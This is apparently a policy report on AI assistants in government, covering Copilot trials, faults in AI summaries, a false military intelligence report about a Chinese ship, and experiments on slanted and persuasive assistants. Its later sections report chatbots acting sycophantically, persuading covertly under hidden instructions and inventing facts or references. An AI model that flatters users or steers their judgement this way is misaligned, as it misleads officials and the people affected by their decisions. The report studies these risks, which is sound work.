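The Department for Business and Trade was the only one of the five to time people and mark their work. It recruited 11 staff, six with Copilot and five without. One group summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email about them to senior colleagues. The other group analysed an invented dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide. A second analyst scored the work from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for quality, which covered format, tone and presentation.

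| Task | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without | Minutes and seconds with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Making a slide | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 10:47 / 18:30 |

Copilot users wrote better summaries in less than a third of the time. They also made slides faster, but the slides were much less accurate, which a measure of speed alone would have missed. In Excel, they worked more slowly and produced worse results.

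The samples are tiny. Three people with Copilot and two without did the summaries. Even if both non-users were slower than all three users, chance alone would produce that order one time in ten. The marking may not have been entirely blind, since some Copilot users added the department's standard notice that AI had helped. Unless somebody removed it, the marker could tell which work was theirs. The poor results in Excel may be out of date, because newer models are better at this kind of work.

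The timed tasks are still a useful check on the diaries. In the diaries, staff reported that Copilot saved them 0.6 hours each time they used it for data analysis and 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes, on each email. In the timed sessions, the difference for emails was 13 seconds, and both groups wrote the whole email in less than 12 minutes, yet the department considers the two email results similar. Real emails may take longer than the one in the test, though hardly enough to explain all of the gap.

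The other evaluations measured quality by asking people about their own work. In the Department for Work and Pensions, 73% of users said Copilot had improved the quality of their work. After adjustment, users' satisfaction with that quality was 0.49 points higher than non-users' on a seven-point scale. In Australia, 61% of users reported an improvement. Users with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said the tool helped them write and concentrate. These answers show that people liked the results, but not whether the work was correct, because someone who has missed an error will be just as satisfied as someone whose work contains none.

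In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, 22% of respondents said that Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact, 43% said it had not, and 11% did not know. The 43% could include people who saw a hallucination and believed it. Staff spent less time than usual checking in about half of the email tasks, but more time than usual in 30% of the slide tasks. Some told interviewers that they might not check an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. However, an official who reads an unchecked summary before writing advice can pass on its mistakes without sharing the summary itself.

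Policy staff in the cross-government trial found that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that contained contrasting opinions. At the Department for Business and Trade, people in legal and policy jobs used Copilot for simple tasks but did not think it especially useful for their main work. A submission to a minister usually has to weigh contrasting opinions, so these complaints are more relevant to its use for advice than the general satisfaction scores are.

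Copilot's work can also be hard to recognise. Among managers who answered one of the Australian surveys, 61% could not confidently identify it.

### Senior staff and the use of saved time

The results by grade suggest that Copilot helps the people who write papers more than the people who read them. British officials from senior executive officer to Grade 6, roughly the middle of the civil service, estimated that it saved them more than 29 minutes a day. Officials in most grades thought Copilot saved the most time in drafting, but senior civil servants, who include the heads of directorates and departments, found it most useful for working with others in Teams. On average, about 45% of these senior officials agreed that they had gained each benefit listed in the survey, compared with about 55% of officials in the middle grades.

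Australia's senior executives were very positive about Copilot (93%, the highest of any grade) and were more likely than most other staff to use it for meeting summaries, but more junior grades saved the most time. The Australian Treasury gave licences to six senior executives but left their experience out of its evaluation. At the UK Department for Business and Trade, satisfaction did not differ significantly by grade.

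This fits the expectation that AI assistants' output reaches senior officials mainly through their staff's drafts, but meeting summaries are an exception. A senior official who missed a meeting and reads only the summary relies on it to learn what colleagues agreed and who objected.

The trials showed only vaguely what people did with the time they saved. The Government Digital Service could not identify how users spent it, though many said they were doing more strategic work. In the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who answered the question had used the time for other tasks, and around 60% said they improved the quality of their work or planned ahead. About 40% of Australian users moved time to activities such as strategic planning, mentoring and meeting outside groups. At the Department for Business and Trade, some users went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

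The same department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, and the six colleagues it interviewed had not noticed any improvement. It had collected little data on this, and so few people might easily miss a small change. But a department could save thousands of hours and still give its minister the same or worse advice if it spent that time producing more documents.

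### Whether the advice changed

None of the five evaluations compared the content of advice written with and without Copilot. None counted the options in a submission, examined whether the recommendation differed, or followed a paper to the person who had to decide. This is the largest gap in the trials for the concentrated-channel argument. The trials show that many officials use assistants and often like them, which supports the first condition, but they provide almost no evidence for the third, that the outputs change what officials believe or decide.

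Suppose an official uses Copilot to summarise the replies to a consultation, and the summary omits a workable option that only two small charities proposed. The official drafts a submission from the summary in half the usual time. It describes three options accurately and clearly, and the minister chooses one. The official would report saving time and producing better work, and a marker who checked only the facts and presentation might give the submission full marks, even though the minister never heard of the charities' option.

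An assistant could just as easily add an option, for example by suggesting a third to a tired drafter who would have stopped at two. The Australian Treasury came closest to looking for this when it asked whether Copilot was improving workflows and encouraging new approaches to problems. It found no evidence of progress on either, but the 14-week trial may have been too short, and many of the volunteers hardly used Copilot.

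The Treasury also noted that Copilot's effects are hard to trace because staff usually revise work before it is final. Revision may remove an assistant's influence, as when a lawyer restores a missing objection. But a private secretary could rewrite every sentence of a submission without knowing that the assistant had left out an option, which would hide its influence without removing it.

### A trial of advice

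The Treasury recommended testing AI products in an experiment once they had matured. An experiment on advice could build on the Department for Business and Trade's timed tasks, with more participants and a different way of marking.

Sixty officials who normally write submissions would each receive two dossiers, one at a time. Each dossier would contain statistics, consultation replies, legal advice and an objection from another department. The organisers could base the dossiers on real decisions but change enough details that neither the officials nor the model could recall what the government did. Beforehand, a panel of specialists would list every workable option in the dossier and the facts that a minister would need. Some of these would appear only once, deep in an annex.

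Each official would spend half a day briefing one dossier with the department's assistant and half a day briefing the other without it. A random draw would decide which dossier each official briefed with the assistant and which they briefed first, so that 30 people would brief each dossier with the assistant and 30 without it. Those who finished early with the assistant could use the remaining time to read more, as they might at work.

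Before marking, somebody would put all the submissions into the same format and delete any notice about AI. Specialists and former private secretaries would then mark them without knowing how the officials had written them. They would record which of the listed options and facts each one contained, how fairly it described the options, what it recommended and how confidently. If w is a person's score with the assistant and o the same person's score without it, the average effect is

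D = [(w₁ − o₁) + (w₂ − o₂) + … + (w₆₀ − o₆₀)] / 60

Because each official is compared with themselves, a few unusually good drafters can't produce the result, as they could when two people were compared with three. Any difference in difficulty between the two dossiers mostly cancels out, because half the officials brief each dossier with the assistant and half without.

Recommendations need a separate comparison, because nobody can tell from a single submission whether the assistant influenced it. Suppose the 30 officials without the assistant split evenly between stricter and lighter regulation, while 24 of the 30 with it recommend stricter regulation. Every submission may be defensible, but a gap this large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, so the assistant has probably influenced the recommendations. The marks for options and facts would help show whether it did so by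 drawing attention to good evidence or by leaving some out.

The organisers could test whether the briefing chain corrects such shifts by having private secretaries who do not know the experiment's purpose cut each submission to one page. They would then check whether a lost option reappears and whether the recommendations still differ. They could also give another 30 officials an assistant built on a different developer's model, which would be useful to any department that keeps a second supplier ready.

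Officials who knew they were in a study might check the assistant's work more carefully than usual, so the experiment could understate the effect. The results would also apply only to the model tested, and the department would have to repeat at least part of the experiment when its supplier replaced that model. The experiment would take the 60 officials a total of 60 working days. If the Government Digital Service's estimate is right, five Copilot users save more time than that in a year.

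## Summaries and research notes as a filter on what officials see

Summarising was among government staff's favourite uses of Copilot, but the trials recorded little about what the summaries left out. An official who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing. An American military case from 2026 shows how far such a mistake can spread.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The resulting intelligence report claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. It circulated through the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran.

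The account in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* rests entirely on four people CNN did not name. All four told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the original intelligence, did not comment.

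The mistake began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, its cargo list. The analyst, who worked at Special Operations Command, asked the chatbot about it. Manifests often describe goods briefly, and many industrial parts have both civilian and military uses, so the most accurate answer may have been a list of possibilities. The analyst's question is not public, but asking what the cargo was would have left more room for a harmless explanation than asking whether it could be nuclear.

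The chatbot's conclusion drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Accounts differ on who combined the two. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it both. If the analyst chose the material, at least one person knew what the answer was based on, but if the chatbot found it, perhaps nobody did. In both versions, the chatbot reduced several pieces of evidence of different quality to a single conclusion, and a reader could no longer tell how much each one contributed.

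Using AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report probably did the most damage, because it hid that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Military officials trust such documents, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Under American intelligence agencies' analytic standards, analysts should describe the quality of their sources and explain how uncertain they are. Nothing published shows whether this report did either, but according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated it as accurate.

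An invented example shows how much a missing estimate of uncertainty can matter. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 suspicious ships carry nuclear components. A chatbot correctly flags 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 ships. A commander who boarded all 189 flagged ships would find nuclear components on fewer than half of them, even though a 1% error rate on innocent ships sounds low. If the chatbot's report simply states what a ship is carrying, the commander has no reason to do this calculation.

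Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials checked the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with the discovery. Rereading the report would probably not have exposed the error, since a false claim can be consistent with everything around it.

It isn't clear why they checked the report. If such checks are routine before any boarding, that would be reassuring, though this one came very late. If somebody just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew about the error. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that the military has no single standard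 for verifying AI output.

One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Others described pressure to produce reports faster and thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools. Researchers have studied this tendency more directly in experiments on automation bias.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The senators want strong professional standards to ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee that, and none has eliminated human errors either. A rule that claims from a model be marked in every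 report would be easier to enforce, and in this case commanders would have known what to check.

### Four faults and how often they occur

Suppose a charity writes to a fisheries ministry: "In our survey of two coastal towns, 60% of fishers said they would accept a smaller quota if they were compensated." A summary of this sentence can go wrong in four ways.

- **Omission:** it drops the words "if they were compensated", which may be the most expensive part of the policy.
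- **Overgeneralisation:** the fishers of two towns become "fishers", or 60% becomes "most of the industry".
- **Invented content:** it adds that the ministry's own figures show the same thing, when the charity wrote nothing of the kind.
- **Lost attribution:** it gives the 60% as a plain fact, so that the minister doesn't know that it came from a charity's own survey.

Each version could be clear and well written. The faults can also easily occur together, and the ship report seems to have contained both invented content and claims that had lost their attribution.

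In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarise scientific texts and checked whether the 4,900 summaries made broader claims than the originals. A summary might, for example, turn a finding about the patients in a study into a statement about patients in general. Three models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

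They also compared models' summaries with ones written by people, and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for overgeneralising. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that the models were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise, as is often assumed. If people overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The models' odds would be 0.25 × 4.85, or about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries, less than three times the human rate. That would still be a large difference for a minister deciding whether a small study applies to the whole country.

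Some of the most careful measurements of omission and invention in AI summaries come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), doctors checked notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of consultations. About 1.5% of the sentences in the notes contained something invented, and about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts were missing from the notes but should have been included or checked for relevance. The doctors classed 44% of the inventions as major, compared with about 17% of the omissions.

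A rate of 1.5% per sentence sounds low, but summaries contain many sentences. If errors fell independently, the chance of at least one invention in a summary of n sentences would be

P = 1 − (1 − 0.015)ⁿ

For 30 sentences, this is about 36%. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult documents. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

The best large test of attribution is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of answers about the news by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in the early summer of 2025. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The assistants had to find the news themselves, which is harder than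 summarising a document that an official has uploaded, so the results are a better guide to research notes than to summaries.

These percentages have different denominators (summaries, sentences and answers), so readers can't use them to tell which fault is most common. All three studies also tested models that now have successors. The Maritime Executive is probably right that the latest models invent less, but governments don't always use them.

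### Consult and the rare response

Consult, the British government's tool for analysing public consultations, finds themes in the replies to a question and assigns each reply to one or more of them. The minister may then see a list of themes with the number of people who raised each one.

The AI tool Consult had its first live use on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as fillers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in May 2025 that the tool had analysed more than 2,000 responses and that its results were nearly identical to those of officials.

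This is good evidence that Consult can identify common views. But if only two of 2,000 people proposed a workable alternative to the government's plan, a tool that missed both could still agree with officials on 99.9% of the responses. Missing the two small charities in the earlier example would likewise barely affect the result. A better test would score rare proposals separately and have officials sort the replies before seeing Consult's labels, since people who start from a plausible label may simply accept it.

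A count of themes can mislead even when every label is correct, because one letter from a regulator explaining why a plan is illegal may matter more than 500 copies of a campaign's standard email. Officials can allow for this if they know who wrote what, so Consult's results should always link to the original responses. Somebody should also read in full the replies that fit none of the themes.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

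The Home Office tools are further from ministers, but they affect individuals more seriously. Open Rights Group reports that the interview summariser and the country information search both run on GPT-4o, one of the three models with high rates of overgeneralisation in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The study used scientific texts, so its percentages don't apply directly to these tools. But an asylum claim can depend on the kind of detail that overgeneralisation loses, such as whether someone was threatened once or repeatedly, or whether the threat came from the police or a neighbour.

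In the Home Office's own pilot, published in April 2025, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or had missing information, and the department removed them from the pilot. Among caseworkers, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. Caseworkers' opinions may be too favourable if they formed them after the department removed the flawed summaries. The department made the tool available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

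On 12 October 2026, Open Rights Group published findings based on six freedom of information responses, ministers' answers to eleven parliamentary questions and two ministerial letters. Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July, and error rates among those were higher than in the pilot. The group states that there is no quality assurance for the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with these checks unless it means that nobody routinely reviews each summary before a caseworker uses it.

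Suppose the tool produced 10,000 summaries in those four months. Specialists would have checked 30. If 9% were faulty, there would be 900 bad summaries, and the checks would probably find about three of them, with a 6% chance of finding none. A large enough random sample can give a rough idea of the error rate, but it does almost nothing to protect the person whose summary is wrong.

That protection depends on the caseworkers. The Home Office says that they, not the tools, decide claims, and its pilot found that the summaries saved them about 23 minutes per case. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript can correct a bad summary, but will save less time. The department has refused to release information about staff training or the prompts it uses. The prompts matter because they may specify what is relevant. An instruction to focus on inconsistencies, for example, would produce a very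 different summary from an instruction to focus on evidence of danger.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice an omission. Claimants still aren't told when AI has summarised their interview, according to Open Rights Group, so they have little reason to ask for the summary. In an opinion the group commissioned in March 2026, a lawyer argues that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law. The group is campaigning to ban AI from immigration decisions, and a court might disagree with its lawyer. But showing claimants the summary would take little effort and, like the check that stopped the boarding, would let someone compare a text with what it is supposed to describe.

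### References to studies that do not exist

Official reports are filters too, because few ministers read the research that the reports cite. In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. One was a paper on anxiety in adolescents attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS she had not written it.

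The White House blamed formatting problems and published a corrected version. The government did not confirm that anyone had used AI, but The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker associated with OpenAI's software. The marker is stronger evidence of AI use than a suspicious writing style. Somebody probably used ChatGPT to find or arrange references, though the marker doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the argument. NOTUS also found that the report misdescribed some real studies, which is harder to spot because the references lead to actual papers.

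The consultancy Deloitte made similar mistakes in a review of Australia's system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The country's employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

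The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. This may be true, since the consultants could have reached their conclusions by examining the system itself. But Rudge pointed out that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If so, the references gave officials a false impression of how much evidence supported the review.

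In both cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. A reference is unusually easy to check because anyone can search for the title. Omissions can't be found this way, and a submission to a minister may stay confidential for years. Omissions are therefore probably more common, relative to invented references, than the known cases of AI errors in government papers suggest.

### How well people do the same job

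People also leave things out and distort what they read. Davis and Eustice complained about officials who did so deliberately. Honest mistakes are probably more common, and the press coverage of the Chinese ship contains several. Israel National News and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) both attribute the remarks that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" to a single source. The Indian Express and TechRadar attribute them to two different people, so one source appears to corroborate the other. TechRadar's headline also changes nuclear components to nuclear arms. These are examples of lost attribution and overgeneralisation. Journalists may use AI too, but people made such mistakes long before chatbots existed.

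In an early test in 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission had staff and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know the source of each summary gave the staff 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. Today's models are far better, so the model's score is out of date. But the test also showed that competent people lost almost a fifth of the marks when summarising documents they had time to read.

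Without an assistant, officials often would not read every response to a large consultation carefully. If an official spent three minutes on each of the 50,000 responses to the water review, the job would take 2,500 hours, or about 340 working days. A department would have to divide the work among many people, hire a contractor or read only a sample. Reading a random 5% of the responses would give a good picture of the common views. But if only two people had proposed a good alternative, there would be about a 90% chance that nobody read either response. An assistant that goes through every response might find them.

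One clear advantage of human summarisers is that a minister can ask them what they left out and why. They may not remember everything, but they can describe what they were looking for. A model asked the same question will produce a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it wrote the summary. It can, however, reread the original and list points missing from the summary, and an official can check that list against the document.

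Officials and an assistant could divide the work according to their strengths. The assistant could read all the responses and write a summary that links every claim to its source. Before reading the summary, officials would read a random sample of the originals, the replies that fit no theme, and those from people with special knowledge. If the summary left out a serious point they had found, it would probably have left out others. This would take some of the time the assistant saved, but in a consultation as large as the water review there would be plenty left.

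## Whether an assistant's drafts and answers change its user's judgement

A faulty summary misleads an official by changing or hiding the facts. An assistant might also influence an official who has all the facts, through the sentences it suggests, the case it makes in conversation or the option it recommends. The government trials of Copilot hardly tested for this, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other people, most of whom signed up online for a small payment. That evidence bears on the third condition of the concentrated-channel argument, which is that an assistant's outputs change what officials believe or decide.

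### Drafting with a slanted assistant

Much of the later work builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, as many email programs do. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue that social media is good when it helped some of these writers, and that it is bad when it helped the others. They had to repeat the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side.

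People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Some people with an assistant probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but on average they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. Their opinions also changed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

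Researchers often express such differences as an effect size:

d = (average with the assistant − average without it) / standard deviation

The effect (d) was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical user of the favourable assistant thought better of social media than about 58% of the people who wrote alone. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

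Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The assistant had the most effect on the text of people who finished in under 160 seconds. That may be because they cared less about the subject, but officials also draft in a hurry.

Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 experiment, has since run a larger one with colleagues. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. They included people who had accepted none of the suggestions, so just reading them apparently shifted people's views.

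*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people working with an opinionated assistant, offers a possible explanation. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but if its explanation is right, an official could agree with every sentence in a submission even though they would have written a different submission without the assistant. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. This is a personal habit, not a tested remedy, but it would take a drafter only a few minutes.

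Both experiments used assistants with a strong and consistent slant. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary assistant would probably mix its arguments more and have a smaller effect on any one question.

### Conversation

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans played the mayor of a city. They divided spare money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, discussed the split with a chatbot and then divided the money again. The researchers gave some participants a liberal chatbot, some a conservative one and the rest a neutral one, all based on GPT-3.5, and did not tell them about any slant.

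In one of the experiments closest to what a minister might do with a spending plan, participants discussed a budget with a chatbot, and 48% of them asked for its opinion. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to a liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. About half of those with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but they changed their budgets about as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising the slant slightly reduces its influence.

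The three chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about an equitable society. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested framing more directly with 336 people deciding whether to change American defence spending. Participants whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those who had a neutral one. An official might find nothing wrong with such an answer even after checking every fact in it.

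*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a chatbot can move people's political views when it tries. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models moved people's agreement by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Appeals to moral values moved people less than the basic instruction did, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

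Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study also found that two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A supplier that updates the model in an assistant may therefore change how persuasive the assistant is, even if nobody intends this and the name stays the same.

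*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up.

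These effects fade. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up, mostly after ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters less when a minister decides the same afternoon than when they are forming a general outlook.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions or give money to charity, as well as change their opinions. The chatbots could prompt such actions, but their effects on opinions did not predict their effects on actions. An experiment that measures only opinions is therefore a poor guide to how an official will act.

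### Recommendations to real officials

Some experiments have given government employees advice, mainly to test for two kinds of misuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Selective adherence means accepting advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it otherwise. Officials with automation bias need to doubt the machine more, while those prone to selective adherence need to take unwelcome advice more seriously.

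In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in the Netherlands respond to advice from algorithms and human experts. Participants decided which teacher should lose a contract. They saw a prediction about the teachers, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

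The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to this kind of bias. If so, the result may be weak evidence about officials elsewhere, or about the same officials ten years later.

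The finding on automation bias is also narrower than it sounds, because it means only that people trusted an algorithm no more than an expert who gave the same advice. They could still have trusted both too much, and a private secretary who treats a chatbot's note like an expert's would show no automation bias by this measure.

Another Dutch study, *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), did find selective adherence among officials. In it, 124 police officers responded to recommendations from an AI system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining the system's reasoning made no difference. This may have been partly good sense, if their judgement was often better than the system's. But the officers could gain little from advice they accepted only when they already agreed with it.

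In a laboratory task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and in 0.3% of the cases where it agreed. Over many trials, their own judgements became more biased too. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found a similar effect in an invented medical task, where people who had used a biased system kept making its errors after they lost access to it.

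Few experiments have involved officials, and even fewer have involved senior policymakers. The participants in the two Dutch studies were civil servants and police officers, not ministers. They received brief predictions and recommendations, which are much simpler than the pages of fluent argument a chatbot can give a minister.

### Sycophancy and the wish for confirmation

A sycophantic chatbot can affect its user's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right, less willing to make amends, and more trusting of the chatbot. The Transmitter notes that people in such experiments often call sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

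*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect extends to politics. In experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made views on political topics more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots did this mainly by presenting one-sided facts, not through praise. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased.

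However, an experiment with 1,968 people found that GPT-4 weakened political attitudes but did not strengthen them (*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*). Both findings could be true if people who already hold a view firmly have little room to hold it more firmly. Sycophancy would then matter most for a leader who is leaning one way but hasn't decided.

A little arithmetic shows how agreement can mislead such a leader. After an adviser agrees with a plan, the odds that the plan is right should become

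odds after = odds before × P(adviser agrees | plan is right) / P(adviser agrees | plan is wrong)

Suppose a minister is 60% sure that a plan is good, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A candid adviser agrees with 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so the adviser's agreement triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A sycophantic assistant agrees with 90% of good plans and 70% of bad ones. Its agreement should raise the minister's confidence only to 66%, but a minister who thinks the assistant is candid will raise it to 82%. An objection from the same assistant should lower the minister's confidence from 60% to 33%, because the assistant objects to 30% of bad plans and 10% of good ones.

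A leader who wants confirmation is unlikely to use the answers this way. He can reword a question until he likes the reply, then stop asking. South Korean politicians got opposing answers from Gemini by asking it different questions, and each could have taken the reply as independent support. Selective adherence makes this worse, because the leader ignores the assistant's occasional objections. An assistant may therefore speed up such a leader's decisions more than it changes them.

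Aides flattered leaders long before chatbots existed, and a special adviser who guessed the minister's answer from an earlier paper was hardly an independent check. But others in the private office may notice when a minister takes an aide's flattery too seriously, whereas nobody else is present when a minister talks privately with a chatbot.

### Whether warnings help

An obvious remedy is to warn users. Besides Naaman's team, three groups have tested this: Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*; and Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

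| Experiment | What the assistant did | What users were told | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naaman's team, over 2,500 people | Suggested slanted text for an essay | The AI could be wrong or biased | No protection found |
| Orchinik and Rand, 3,208 Americans | Mostly argued against the user's political view | Chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may select facts | Opinions moved 48% less |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 1,500 UK adults | Argued for a campaign's policy | Some saw an "AI-generated" label; others also saw the chatbot's instructions | The label had no effect; the instructions cut the shift from about 13 points to 6 |
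| Ibrahim and colleagues, 2,610 people | Took the user's side in a real quarrel | It may agree with you even when you are wrong | Less trust, but no clear change in users' judgement |

The label failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI, just as an official who opens Copilot does. People who saw the chatbot's instructions learned something new, that the chatbot had been told to favour one side and to hide this.

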